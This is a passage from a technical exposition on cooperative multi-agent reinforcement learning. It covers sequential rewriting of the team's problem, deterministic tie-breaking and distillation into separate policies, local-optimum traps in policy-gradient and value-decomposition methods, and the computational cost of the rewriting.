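$$\eta_1(s) = \mu_1(s),\qquad \eta_2(s) = \mu_2\big(s,\eta_1(s)\big),\qquad \dots,\qquad \eta_n(s) = \mu_n\big(s,\eta_1(s),\dots,\eta_{n-1}(s)\big).$$

Each $\eta_k$ depends only on the state, so together they are separate policies.

In the two-by-two game, an optimal coordination policy might have agent 1 choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and agent 2 choose the opposite action. If the procedure breaks agent 1's tie by choosing 0, then $\eta_1 = 0$ and $\eta_2 = \mu_2(0) = 1$. The team then always plays (0, 1) and earns 10, so agent 2 no longer needs a response to 1.

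We can run the procedure before deployment and give each agent a table with one action per state. Or each agent can store the whole coordination policy and compute the chain up to its own action whenever it has to act. For ten agents with five actions each, the first stage of the procedure covers 2,441,406 lists of earlier choices in each state. The chain passes through only ten of them, including the empty list, so an implementation can skip the rest.

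### Why an optimal policy loses nothing

Ye and colleagues state that the deterministic policy is optimal because the original one was, but they leave out the step in between. To fill it in, let $x$ be any state of the sequential MDP, including the intermediate ones, and let $Q^{*}_\Gamma(x,a)$ be the optimal value of taking action $a$ there. Define

$$\Delta(x,a) = W^{*}(x) - Q^{*}_\Gamma(x,a).$$

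This is what the decision maker gives up if it takes $a$ now and acts optimally from then on, and it is never negative. Write $\gamma' = \gamma^{1/n}$ for the discount factor of $\Gamma(M)$. For every policy $\pi$,

$$J_\Gamma^{*} - J_\Gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} (\gamma')^{\tau}\, \Delta(x_\tau,a_\tau)\right].$$

A policy's total shortfall is the discounted sum of what it gives up at each micro-step. This follows because $\Delta(x_\tau,a_\tau)$ is the expected value of $W^{*}(x_\tau) - r_\tau - \gamma' W^{*}(x_{\tau+1})$, where $r_\tau$ is the reward at micro-step $\tau$. When we discount these terms and add them up, every $W^{*}$ after the first cancels, leaving the optimal value at the start minus the policy's discounted rewards.

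If $\pi$ is optimal, the left-hand side is zero. The terms on the right are nonnegative, so they must all be zero. Therefore, in every state it can reach, an optimal policy gives positive probability only to optimal actions.

The deterministic policy $\mu$ always picks an action that has positive probability under $\pi$. From the same start, $\mu$ can therefore reach only states that $\pi$ can reach, and in those states it picks only optimal actions. Its shortfall is zero, so $\mu$ is optimal too. The separate policies $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_n$ produce the same joint actions as $\mu$, so by the value theorem they are optimal for the team.

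The proof holds if $\mu$ picks any action with positive probability, even if it isn't the most likely one. The procedure can therefore break ties in any way, as long as it breaks each tie once for the whole team.

### What a merely good policy can lose

Learned policies are rarely exactly optimal, so it matters how an agent picks an action from its policy. Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1. If the agent samples from the policy, its average reward is 0.6. If it always takes the most likely action, its reward is 0, because the two good actions split 0.6 of the probability between them and each is less likely than the bad one.

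We can bound the damage. Suppose the value of $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below the optimum in every state of $\Gamma(M)$. Its shortfall in state $x$ is at least the average of $\Delta(x,a)$ over the actions it takes there, because later mistakes can only add to it. The most likely of $|A|$ actions has a probability of at least $1/|A|$, so

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\Delta(x,a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|A|}\,\Delta\big(x,\mu(x)\big).$$

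The deterministic policy therefore gives up at most $|A|\varepsilon$ at each micro-step. Adding up the discounted losses gives

$$J_\Gamma^{*} - J_\Gamma(\mu) \;\le\; \frac{|A|\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma'}.$$

To express the loss in the team's original problem, we divide by $\gamma^{(n-1)/n}$, as before.

This is a weak guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound in $\Gamma(M)$ is about $58\varepsilon$ for two agents with three actions each, and about $240\varepsilon$ for five agents with five actions each. The discount factor $\gamma'$ approaches 1 as the team grows, so more mistakes can accumulate before discounting makes them negligible. The factor $|A|$ can't be improved in general. For example, if 99 of 100 actions give a reward of 1 and the remaining one gives 0 but is slightly more likely than the others, sampling has an expected reward of about 0.99, while choosing the most likely action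 gives 0.

It also matters that $\varepsilon$ covers every state, because after one real step the chain can lead to a state that the original policy reaches with probability only $|A|^{-n}$. A serious mistake there would barely change the value at the start.

If we know the action values of $\pi$, we can avoid the loss by picking the action with the highest value instead of the highest probability. This is one round of policy improvement, so the resulting policy is at least as good as $\pi$ in every state. In the example with three actions, the new policy picks an action with a reward of 1.

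Wang, Ye and Lu (2022) prove in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* that for every joint policy in which the agents' choices depend on each other, some set of separate policies has the same value in every state. In their example, a team plays (A, A) half the time and (B, B) the other half. Their method gives better joint actions higher probabilities, so two equally likely joint actions must be equally good, and the team can play (A, A) every time without losing value.

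With policies of this kind, the most likely joint action is also the best one, but choosing the most likely action for one agent at a time can miss it. Suppose the joint action (0, 0) has a probability of 0.4, and (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) have 0.2 each. Agent 1 plays 1 with a total probability of 0.6, so this method picks 1 for agent 1 and ends with a joint action that is half as likely as (0, 0) and worse.

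### Fitting separate policies by imitation

In large problems we can't list every state, so researchers usually train a neural network for each agent to imitate the coordination policy. Ye and colleagues do this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a team that sees the state $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\pi}\Big[\log \pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \eta_i(a_i \mid s)\Big].$$

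The first term does not depend on the separate policies. The rest splits into one term per agent, and agent $i$'s term is smallest when $\eta_i(a_i \mid s)$ equals the marginal, the overall probability that the coordination policy assigns $a_i$ to agent $i$ in state $s$. The best fit is therefore the product of the marginals. Each agent chooses each action with the same probability as under the coordination policy, but its choices no longer depend on what the others do.

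This can be disastrous. Suppose $n$ agents receive a reward of 1 if they all pick the same one of two options, and nothing otherwise. An optimal coordination policy can let agent 1 toss a fair coin and have everyone else copy the result, so the team always earns 1. After the fit, every agent tosses its own coin. The probability that they all agree is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n} = 2^{1-n},$$

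which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.0625 for five and about 0.002 for ten. More training does not help, because the networks already match their targets as well as separate policies can. The remaining divergence is $(n-1)\log 2$.

The optimality theorem covers the chain of deterministic choices but not imitation of a random policy. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, however, the fitted policies performed about as well as the coordination policy.

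*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example in which three agents must name numbers that add up to 10. If the team always names 4, 3 and 3, separate policies can reproduce this. But an equally successful team might have agent 1 pick 3 or 4 at random, agent 2 name 3, and agent 3 name whatever number brings the total to 10. After distillation into separate policies, agents 1 and 3 randomise independently, so the team succeeds only half the time.

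Trained systems fail in the same way. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) trained three existing path-finding methods on a corridor where two agents have to swap places, so one must wait while the other goes first. Each method produced all four combinations of going and waiting about equally often, so about half of the joint actions ended in a collision or a standstill. These agents communicate, but each still draws its final action separately. The paper's own method makes the agents exchange and revise provisional choices before they commit. The share of valid joint actions was 94.8% with four rounds of revision and 99.9% with twelve.

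Imitation with a squared error has a different flaw, because it can average incompatible plans. In a task from *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026), two agents should play either (−1, +1) or (+1, −1). An agent that can't see what decided between the two plans learns the average action, 0, which belongs to neither.

We can avoid these problems by making the coordination policy deterministic before fitting anything to it. The marginals of a deterministic policy give each agent's action a probability of 1, so their product reproduces the policy exactly. If we instead fit first and then take each agent's most likely action, we can get a joint action that the team never plays. Suppose the team plays (1, 0) with a probability of 0.4, and (0, 1) and (0, 2) with 0.3 each. Each agent's most likely action is 0, but (0, 0) has a probability of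 0 under the team's policy.

### Tie-breaking rules and shared random numbers

Garrido-Merchán seems to contradict the distillation theorem. He proves that the joint-action MDP has the same optimal value as the team's problem, but adds that the reduction is exact only under centralised execution. When agents act separately, he calls the reduction a structural analogy, because in general they can't each pick their part of an optimal joint action without a shared tie-breaking convention or random seed.

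The two results differ in what the agents receive. Ye and colleagues' procedure runs once, breaks every tie, and gives each agent its own policy, so the agents have nothing left to coordinate. Garrido-Merchán's warning applies to agents that know which joint actions are optimal but must choose among them on their own. In the two-by-two game, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both optimal. If each agent independently picks one of them at random and plays its own action from that pair, all four cells are equally likely and the average reward is 2.25 instead of 10. A larger penalty at (0, 0) could make this average arbitrarily low. If the agents share a rule for choosing between the two, the theorem applies again.

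The rule has to apply to joint actions. If each agent instead takes the lowest-numbered action that appears in *some* optimal joint action, both choose 0 and the team gets −20. One rule that works gives agent 1 its lowest-numbered optimal action, then gives agent 2 its lowest-numbered best reply to that action, and so on through the team. Every agent computes the same assignments, so the team plays (0, 1).

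Boutilier discusses such rules in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*. Agents can follow conventions imposed on them in advance, which he also calls social laws, or learn to coordinate through repeated play. The value of reaching a state depends on whether the team can coordinate once it gets there, so in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* he adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the problem and extends value iteration to the larger problem.

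A small calculation shows why this is useful. Suppose two agents earn 1 at every step in which they pick the same one of two options, and $\gamma = 0.9$. With a convention, this is worth 10. Without one, they can pick at random until they happen to match and then repeat that choice forever. The value $U$ of this plan satisfies

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.9\,U,$$

so $U$ is about 9.09. If the team could instead take a safe job worth 9.5, it should do so before it has coordinated but not afterwards. An ordinary MMDP does not distinguish these two situations, so it would value the matching game at 10 in both.

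Agents can keep a random policy by sharing random numbers. Before deployment, every agent gets the same random seed. At each real step, the agents use the seed and the step number to generate the same $n$ random numbers. Each agent uses the first number to draw agent 1's action, the second to draw agent 2's action given agent 1's, and so on until it reaches its own. Because all agents make the same draws, the joint action has exactly the distribution of the coordination policy. Averaged over seeds, the team's value is therefore unchanged, and the agents avoid the loss from switching to the most likely action. The agent with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 keeps its average of 0.6.

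Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, state the general principle that each agent can compute any deterministic function of common knowledge by itself, and random functions too if the agents share a seed. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lee and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a task with two valid plans. Agents with independent randomness mixed the two plans, even when they imitated an almost error-free policy. When the agents also received a shared random signal, they mostly kept to one valid plan or the other.

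### What the agents must have in common

The agents can compute the same chain and carry it out only if five assumptions hold. Each assumption can fail even if every agent follows its instructions correctly.

1. **The agents see the same state at the same moment.** Suppose mismatches cost 30 and the team should play (0, 0) in one state and (1, 1) in another. When the state changes from the first to the second, agent 2's sensor is one step late. Agent 1 plays 1, agent 2 plays 0, and the team gets −30. If the agents' observations are merely noisy, a shared seed can still help. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use it for correlated sampling, a way of drawing from slightly different distributions that makes disagreement as unlikely as possible. Agents that regularly have private observations need a different construction.

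2. **They have the same copy of the policy.** Suppose an old policy plays (1, 1) in the game with nine outcomes, and a new one plays (0, 0). If the update reaches only agent 1, the team plays (0, 1) and gets −30, although either version would have earned a positive reward on its own.

3. **They use the same order of agents.** In the two-by-two game, suppose each agent believes that it chooses first and takes its lowest-numbered optimal action. Both pick 0, each expecting the other to answer with 1, and the team gets −20. Any order would have worked if the agents had agreed on it.

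4. **They break ties in the same way.** If two options are equally good and one agent takes the lowest-numbered while the other takes the highest, they never match. The same can happen by accident when both use the same rule. Two processors that add up the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, so a tie on one may not be a tie on the other. It is safer to settle the ties once and distribute the resulting actions, or to make sure that all agents do exactly the same arithmetic.

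5. **They carry out the actions that they computed.** Suppose the team plans (0, 0) in the game with nine outcomes, but one time in ten agent 1's motor slips and it plays 1. Agent 2 has no way of knowing, so the average reward falls from 10 to 6.

Random slips are the easiest of these failures to repair, because we can include them in the model. Let $\nu_i(b_i \mid s,a_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$ does $b_i$ when it intends $a_i$. If the agents slip independently of each other and of the past, the expected reward for the intended joint action $\mathbf{a}$ is

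$$\tilde r(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{\mathbf{b}} \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \nu_i(b_i \mid s,a_i)\Big)\, r(s,\mathbf{b}),$$

and we can average the transition probabilities in the same way. The result is another MMDP, whose actions are intentions, so both the sequential construction and distillation still apply.

The best plan can change as a result. In the two-by-two game, suppose each agent does the opposite of what it intends one time in ten. The plan (0, 1) is then worth 7.21 on average, because a slip by agent 2 leads to the penalty of 20. The plan (1, 1) is worth 8.89, because the penalty occurs only if both agents slip at once. The team should therefore aim for (1, 1), even though it was not optimal without noise. This works only if slips depend solely on the current state and the intended action. If a motor stays broken after it fails, the state must record the fault, and all agents must be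 able to see it.

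## Why not train a separate policy for each agent from the start?

Most popular methods train each agent's own policy directly, without first learning a coordination policy. This seems simpler if the agents will end up with separate policies anyway, but training can stop at a joint policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

### How a team gets stuck

Suppose both agents in the game with nine outcomes play action 1 and earn 5. The best joint action, (0, 0), earns 10. A gradient method moves towards it gradually, so let each agent shift probability $\varepsilon$ from action 1 to action 0. The agents then both play 0 with probability $\varepsilon^2$, both play 1 with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and otherwise mismatch and lose 30. The expected payoff is

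$$10\varepsilon^2 + 5(1-\varepsilon)^2 - 60\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = 5 - 70\varepsilon + 75\varepsilon^2.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the loss from mismatches grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the gain from both agents playing 0 grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. The payoff stays below 5 until $\varepsilon$ passes 14/15.

In the sequential MDP, agent 2 can respond to agent 1's choice. If agent 1 plays 0 with probability $\varepsilon$ and agent 2 copies it, the expected payoff is $5 + 5\varepsilon$, so any increase in $\varepsilon$ raises the payoff.

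| Probability of playing 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 5 | −1.25 | −11.25 | 2.75 | 10 |
| Agent 2 copies agent 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

Agent 2 first has to learn to copy agent 1. If agent 1 plays 0 with probability $\varepsilon$, and agent 2 copies a 0 with probability $q$ and answers it with 1 otherwise, the expected payoff is $5 + \varepsilon(40q - 35)$. Raising $q$ increases this payoff as long as agent 1 sometimes plays 0, but agent 1 gains by playing 0 more often only once $q$ exceeds 7/8. Starting some training episodes just after agent 1 has picked 0 gives agent 2 the practice it needs.

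Separate policies have no such $q$ to adjust, so agent 2 can't play 0 more often after agent 1 plays 0 without also playing it more often after agent 1 plays 1.

Where training ends therefore depends on where it starts. Suppose the agents use only actions 0 and 1, and play 0 with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The expected payoff is $5 - 35p_1 - 35p_2 + 75p_1p_2$, so each agent gains by playing 0 more often only if the other plays 0 with probability above 7/15. If both follow the exact gradient in small steps, $p_1 + p_2$ changes at the rate $75(p_1+p_2) - 70$ until a probability reaches 0 or 1. Every start with $p_1 + p_2$ below 14/15, about 44% of possible starts, leads to the joint action (1, 1).

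### Why gradient methods cannot climb out

Ye and colleagues formalize this observation for multi-agent policy gradient methods, which represent the joint policy as a product of separate policies and follow the gradient of the team's expected reward. They state in Theorem 4.1 that, for some tasks, there is a region of starting parameters with positive volume from which such a method converges to a suboptimal policy if the learning rate is small enough.

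The proof uses a game for two agents with actions 1 to $|A|$. If both pick action $i$ they earn $i$, and a mismatch earns nothing. Suppose both play some $i$ below the best action, and then shift small probabilities $x$ and $y$ to other actions. Their new payoff is at most

$$i(1-x)(1-y) + |A|\,xy = i - i(x+y) + (i+|A|)\,xy.$$

For small $x$ and $y$ the loss $i(x+y)$ outweighs the last term, so $(i,i)$ is a local maximum.

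We still need to show that training can't leave the area around $(i,i)$. We draw a small ball around $(i,i)$ in the space of separate policies and consider the policies inside it whose payoff is at least $i - \delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough, they all lie well inside the ball. A small gradient step from one of these policies doesn't lower the payoff and is too short to leave the ball, so it ends in the same set. The same is true of every later step.

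The theorem assumes that the policies depend smoothly on their parameters, with bounded derivatives, and can represent every combination of separate policies. Softmax policies can only approach deterministic ones, so they don't strictly meet the last condition. But the argument about the ball still works, because they can get arbitrarily close to $(i,i)$.

Many methods use a central critic, which estimates values from the whole team's information, to give each agent a more accurate gradient. This doesn't remove the trap, because in these games even the exact gradient points the wrong way. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) notes that IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, three multi-agent versions of the policy gradient method PPO, all have each agent sample its action independently, so they search among products of separate policies.

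The trap can also arise without heavy penalties. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents earn 2 if both play $a$, 1 if both play $b$, and nothing if they mismatch. If each plays $a$ with a probability below 1/3, the gradient pushes both towards $b$. A central controller that chooses the probabilities $x$ of the joint actions maximises $2x_{aa} + x_{bb}$, which is linear and has no suboptimal local maximum.

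Such traps are common in arbitrary games. Ye and colleagues calculate that a random five-by-five payoff table has on average 25/9, or about 2.8, equilibria in which neither agent randomises. A cell is an equilibrium if its payoff is the largest of the nine in its row and column, which happens with probability 1/9. The same calculation for five agents with five actions each gives an average of $3125/21$, or about 149, equilibria, only one of which is the best.

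A gradient estimated from a finite sample can point the wrong way even when the exact gradient points the right way. In *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, Corrado (2025) attributes some failures to agents that sample independently and by chance produce an unrepresentative mix of joint actions. Suppose both agents in our game pick 0 or 1 with equal probability. Action 0 then earns −10 on average and action 1 earns −12.5, so both agents should move towards 0. But about 32% of batches of four plays contain no (0, 0), and in those batches every 0 earned −30. Corrado's method coordinates the agents' sampling during training to make the batches more representative, which makes convergence to an optimal joint policy more likely. It can't help if the exact gradient is misleading.

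### Value decomposition

Value decomposition methods learn action values instead of adjusting policies directly. Each agent $i$ has its own values $Q_i(s,a_i)$, and the method builds the joint value $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ from them. The link between the two must satisfy the individual-global-max (IGM) condition:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \;\supseteq\; \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(s,a_1)\times\dots\times\arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(s,a_n).$$

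If each agent picks an action that maximizes its own value function, the resulting joint action maximizes the joint value function. The agents can then act separately, and training can find the best joint action without listing all $|A|^n$ possibilities.

The simplest method, VDN, makes $Q$ the sum of the agents' values. QMIX allows any function that never decreases when one of the $Q_i$ increases. Both restrict which payoff tables $Q$ can represent. In the earlier two-by-two game, mismatched actions are best, so agent 1 should prefer 0 if agent 2 plays 1, and 1 if agent 2 plays 0. Under both methods, agent 1's values rank its actions in the same order whatever agent 2 does, so neither method can reproduce this table. If training weights the four cells equally, VDN's closest fit makes (1, 1) look best, with an estimated value of 16.75.

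| Joint action | True reward | Closest sum | Closest table in which (1, 1) is a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −20 | −12.25 | −20 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 10 | 2.25 | 9.67 |
| (1, 1) | 9 | 16.75 | 9.67 |

A later method, QPLEX, satisfies the IGM condition and can represent every table. But Ye and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 shows that for any value decomposition method that can represent every table, there are tasks and starting parameters from which gradient descent on the squared error ends in a suboptimal policy.

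The proof is simplest for methods like QPLEX, which can also choose which of several equally good joint actions the agents' own values favour:

1. Pick any suboptimal joint action $\mathbf{a}^{*}$. Among all tables in which $\mathbf{a}^{*}$ is a maximum, exactly one has the smallest squared error.
2. Choose parameters that represent this table, with each agent strictly preferring its own part of $\mathbf{a}^{*}$.
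3. A small change in the parameters leaves these strict preferences intact. By the IGM condition, $\mathbf{a}^{*}$ therefore remains a maximum of the joint table.
4. The new table is one of those considered in step 1, so its error can't be smaller. The parameters are a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent stays there.

For methods that can represent every table but can't choose how ties are broken, Ye and colleagues construct a game to suit the method.

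In the two-by-two game, take $\mathbf{a}^{*} = (1, 1)$. The closest table in which $(1, 1)$ is a maximum replaces the payoffs 10, 10 and 9 with their average, 29/3. Ye and colleagues report that QPLEX is likely to start out preferring $(1, 1)$, and that its learned values then stay near this table. The team keeps playing $(1, 1)$ and earns 9 instead of 10. QPLEX's implementation modifies some gradients to help it escape from such points, but this is not guaranteed to work.

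Theorem 4.2 doesn't establish how often training from a random start would end up at a local minimum, because the bad starting points in its proof are the local minima themselves. In this respect, it is weaker than Theorem 4.1.

### Improving one agent at a time

Some failures occur because all the agents update their policies at once, each as if the others' policies were fixed. Methods that update the agents one at a time avoid this and have proven guarantees.

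Bertsekas's agent-by-agent policy iteration repeats rounds of multiagent rollout. In each round, the agents take turns switching to their best actions, and the resulting policy becomes the base policy for the next round. A round takes at most $n|A|$ comparisons per state instead of $|A|^n$. An agent keeps its current action if it is already among the best, so the method can't cycle between equally good policies.

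Bertsekas proves that the team's value never falls in any state, and that the method stops after finitely many rounds. Each agent's switch does at least as well as its old action, so playing the new joint action once and then returning to the old policy is no worse than following the old policy throughout. Applying this at every step shows that the new policy as a whole is no worse. There are finitely many deterministic policies and the method never returns to a worse one, so it must stop. When it does, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, so the result is a Nash equilibrium, which Bertsekas calls agent-by-agent optimal. *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the result to a version that saves computation by only partly evaluating each policy before improving it.

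Neither version guarantees the best equilibrium, and the order of agents can determine which one the team reaches. Suppose the game with nine outcomes starts at (0, 1). If agent 1 moves first, it matches agent 2 and the team stops at (1, 1) with a payoff of 5. If agent 2 moves first, it matches agent 1 and the team reaches (0, 0). Bertsekas gives a similar example. But the order doesn't affect the team's value when we solve the sequential MDP in full.

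HAPPO applies the same idea to policies that randomise and that neural networks represent. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from an identity about advantages. The advantage of a joint action is how much more it earns than the current policy does on average, and it splits into one term per agent:

$$A(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(s, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}, a_i).$$

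Agent $i$'s term is the gain from its action, given the actions of the agents before it, when later agents follow their current policies. In the idealised algorithm, the agents update in random order. Each maximises its term, averaged over the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for changing its policy. An agent can always get zero by keeping its current policy, so the total is never negative. With a suitable penalty, the team's expected reward never falls. If every order of agents has a positive probability, every limit point of the sequence of policies is a Nash equilibrium. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains an earlier proof.

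The identity resembles the sequential MDP, but the agents take turns only when updating their policies. When they act, each agent's policy still depends only on the state. At (1, 1) in our game, moving to (0, 0) has an advantage of 5, which splits into −35 for agent 1's move and +40 for agent 2's. Agent 1 would have to accept the loss of 35 before agent 2 could make the gain, so it stays at 1, and agent 2 then has no reason to move either. The team can't leave this poor equilibrium because the update rule prevents its reward from falling.

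The theoretical penalty is impractical. It multiplies the largest KL divergence between the old and new policy in any state by

$$C = \frac{4\gamma\,\max_{s,\mathbf{a}}|A(s,\mathbf{a})|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which for $\gamma = 0.9$ is 360 times the largest advantage. HAPPO instead limits how far the probability of each sampled action can usefully change in one update, and estimates advantages from data. The proofs for the idealised algorithm therefore don't apply to it directly. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) fits HAPPO's objective into a broader framework with the same kind of guarantee, but this too promises only a Nash equilibrium.

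### When separate learning is enough

Separate learning succeeds in games where every equilibrium is optimal. The clearest case is when the joint value is a sum of terms that each depend on only one agent's action. Each agent then maximises its own term regardless of what the others do.

*Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) extends this to values that are sums of terms for pairs of agents. Agent $i$ needs to know an earlier agent's action only if that agent shares a term with agent $i$ or with an agent after $i$ in the order. If no agent can then improve any of its replies, including replies to actions that the team never plays, the joint policy is optimal.

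On a chain where each agent affects only its neighbours, each agent's coordination policy only has to account for the previous agent's action. With ten agents and five actions each, the last agent needs 5 replies per state instead of $5^9$, or 1,953,125.

The reward a team reaches can depend on which of their teammates' actions the agents see. In Ding and colleagues' example, three agents on a chain get a reward of 2 if all play 0 and 1.2 if all play 1. If agent 2 copies agent 1 and agent 3 copies agent 2, agent 1 can raise the team's reward from 1.2 to 2 by switching to 0. In another arrangement, agents 1 and 3 don't see each other's choices. Agent 2 sees both and plays 1 only if both of them do. Agents 1 and 3 would then have to switch together to reach 2, so the team can stay at 1.2.

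Bertsekas points to another favourable case, in which improving one variable at a time finds the overall optimum. Suppose two agents choose any real numbers and earn $-(a_1-a_2)^2-(a_1-3)^2$. If they start at (0, 0) and take turns, agent 1 moves to 1.5, agent 2 follows, agent 1 moves to 2.25, and they continue towards the optimum at (3, 3). They can't get stuck anywhere else because the reward is smooth and strictly concave. If they may choose only whole numbers, they can get stuck at (2, 2) with a reward of −1 instead of 0, because neither gains by moving to 3 alone.

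*Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) examines when agents can learn their own values separately. It considers a team whose reward is the sum of local rewards, each depending on one agent's own state and action. Under a given policy, the team's value splits exactly into local values for every such reward if and only if the transitions are separable. Transitions are separable if the transition matrix is a weighted sum of matrices in which the agents move independently, with weights that add up to 1. For example, a ride-hailing platform might toss a coin to decide which of two drivers takes an order. The drivers' actions depend on each other, but the value still splits because the transitions are an even mixture of two cases in which the drivers move independently.

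If the transitions aren't separable, the error has a bound that depends on how far they are from the nearest separable transitions. Index policies score each agent by its own state and activate the agents with the highest scores. For these policies, the total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents, so the error per agent shrinks as the team grows.

However, Chen and Peng's result concerns the value of a given policy and doesn't guarantee that training finds the best one. It also assumes that the reward is a sum of local rewards. Our game doesn't meet this assumption, because its reward depends on whether the agents' actions match.

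### Noise and entropy

Random exploration can move a team out of a poor equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán warns that noisy independent learners may favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one when players are unsure what the others will do, over one with a higher payoff. But if two agents share a reward and have two actions each, and both matching pairs of actions are strict equilibria, the equilibrium with the higher payoff is also risk-dominant.

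With a shared reward, one simple form of noise even favours the optimum in games of any size. Suppose one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action, picking each option with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the resulting reward. In the long run, the team plays each joint action with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so in the game with nine outcomes it plays (0, 0) more than 99% of the time. But this can take a very long time. To leave (1, 1), an agent must first choose a reward of −30 over 5, which has a probability of about $e^{-35}$, so the team would need on the order of $10^{15}$ revisions.

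Zhang and colleagues remove the local optima by changing the objective. They study agents on a network that react to their own local states and maximise the team's average reward. Without further help, their algorithm provably reaches only an approximately stationary point, where the gradient is small. They then add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is:

$$J_{\iota}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \iota \sum_{i}\sum_{s_i} \omega_i(s_i)\, H\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s_i)\big).$$

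Here $H$ is the entropy, $\iota$ sets the size of the bonus, and the fixed weights $\omega_i$ spread it over agent $i$'s local states. Theorem 5 requires $\iota$ times the smallest weight to exceed a bound on how sharply $J$ curves. Every action must also keep at least a minimum probability during training, and agents must have little influence on distant parts of the network. The new objective then has a single peak, and training converges to it, apart from errors from sampling, approximating values and ignoring distant agents.

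The peak may be a poor policy for the original task. In Zhang and colleagues' game with payoffs of 2 and 1, a direct calculation shows that any $\iota$ above 0.75 leaves a single peak. Just above 0.75, each agent plays $a$ with probability of about 0.91, and the team earns about 1.66 instead of 2.

The loss in reward is much larger in our game. Even if the agents use only actions 0 and 1, $\iota$ must exceed 18.75. At the peak, each agent plays 0 with a probability of about 0.77, and mismatches bring the average reward down to about −4.3, whereas the team would earn 5 by staying in the trap. Zhang and colleagues describe strong entropy as a remedy rather than a universal fix.

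Starting with a large bonus and reducing it gradually works in the two-action version of our game, because the peak moves towards (0, 0) as the bonus shrinks. But Theorem 5 doesn't cover a bonus below the threshold, and the same schedule can fail in other games. In one of Ye and colleagues' test games, two agents have three actions each, and the team's reward is 8 if both play 0, -12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. Under a large bonus, each agent plays 0 slightly less than a third of the time. Playing 0 is better than the other actions only if the other agent plays it more than 3/8 of the time, so both agents abandon it as the bonus shrinks. The team ends with a reward of 0 instead of 8, and MAPPO also got 0 when Ye and colleagues ran it on this game.

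## What does the rewriting cost?

Solving the sequential MDP in full avoids the poor solutions where separate policies can get stuck, but the table of action values doesn't shrink, the horizon becomes about $n$ times as long, and the agents have to choose their actions one after another.

### The table does not shrink

With ten agents and five actions each, a central controller compares 9,765,625 joint actions in every state. In $\Gamma(M)$, the decision maker compares five actions ten times, which takes only 50 numbers. But those numbers must be computed first, and the table that holds them is slightly larger than the controller's.

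For each real state there are $|A|^k$ possible lists of $k$ earlier choices, and each list needs a value for every action of the next agent. Adding up the lists of every length gives

$$|S|\,|A|\,\big(1+|A|+\dots+|A|^{n-1}\big) = |S|\,|A|\,\frac{|A|^n-1}{|A|-1}$$

entries, or 12,207,030 per state in the example. The controller's table has $|S||A|^n$ entries, so the new one is larger by a factor of almost $|A|/(|A|-1)$. This factor is 1.25 with five actions and never exceeds 2, which is why Ye and colleagues give $2|S||A|^n$ as an upper bound. Four fifths of the entries in the example belong to the last agent, and they are exactly the controller's joint action values.

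Exact planning therefore stays exponential in $n$. If the rewards follow no pattern, a planner has to check every joint action, because the last one could still be the best. Choosing in sequence makes it quick to act on a finished table, but no quicker to fill one in. The value of agent 1's first action is the best that the other nine agents can achieve after it, and that depends on $5^9$, or 1,953,125, joint actions.

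The rewriting also doesn't change the number of real states. If the state records the positions of ten robots on a grid of 100 cells, there are $10^{20}$ states before we count any actions.

Computing only the values that the current decision needs avoids the full table. Bertsekas notes that the extra states don't make rollout harder, because it optimises at only one state per stage and never visits most of the others. But rollout only improves on a base policy. In *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, the guaranteed improvement is weaker for rollout one agent at a time than for rollout over whole joint actions, although the two performed comparably in experiments.

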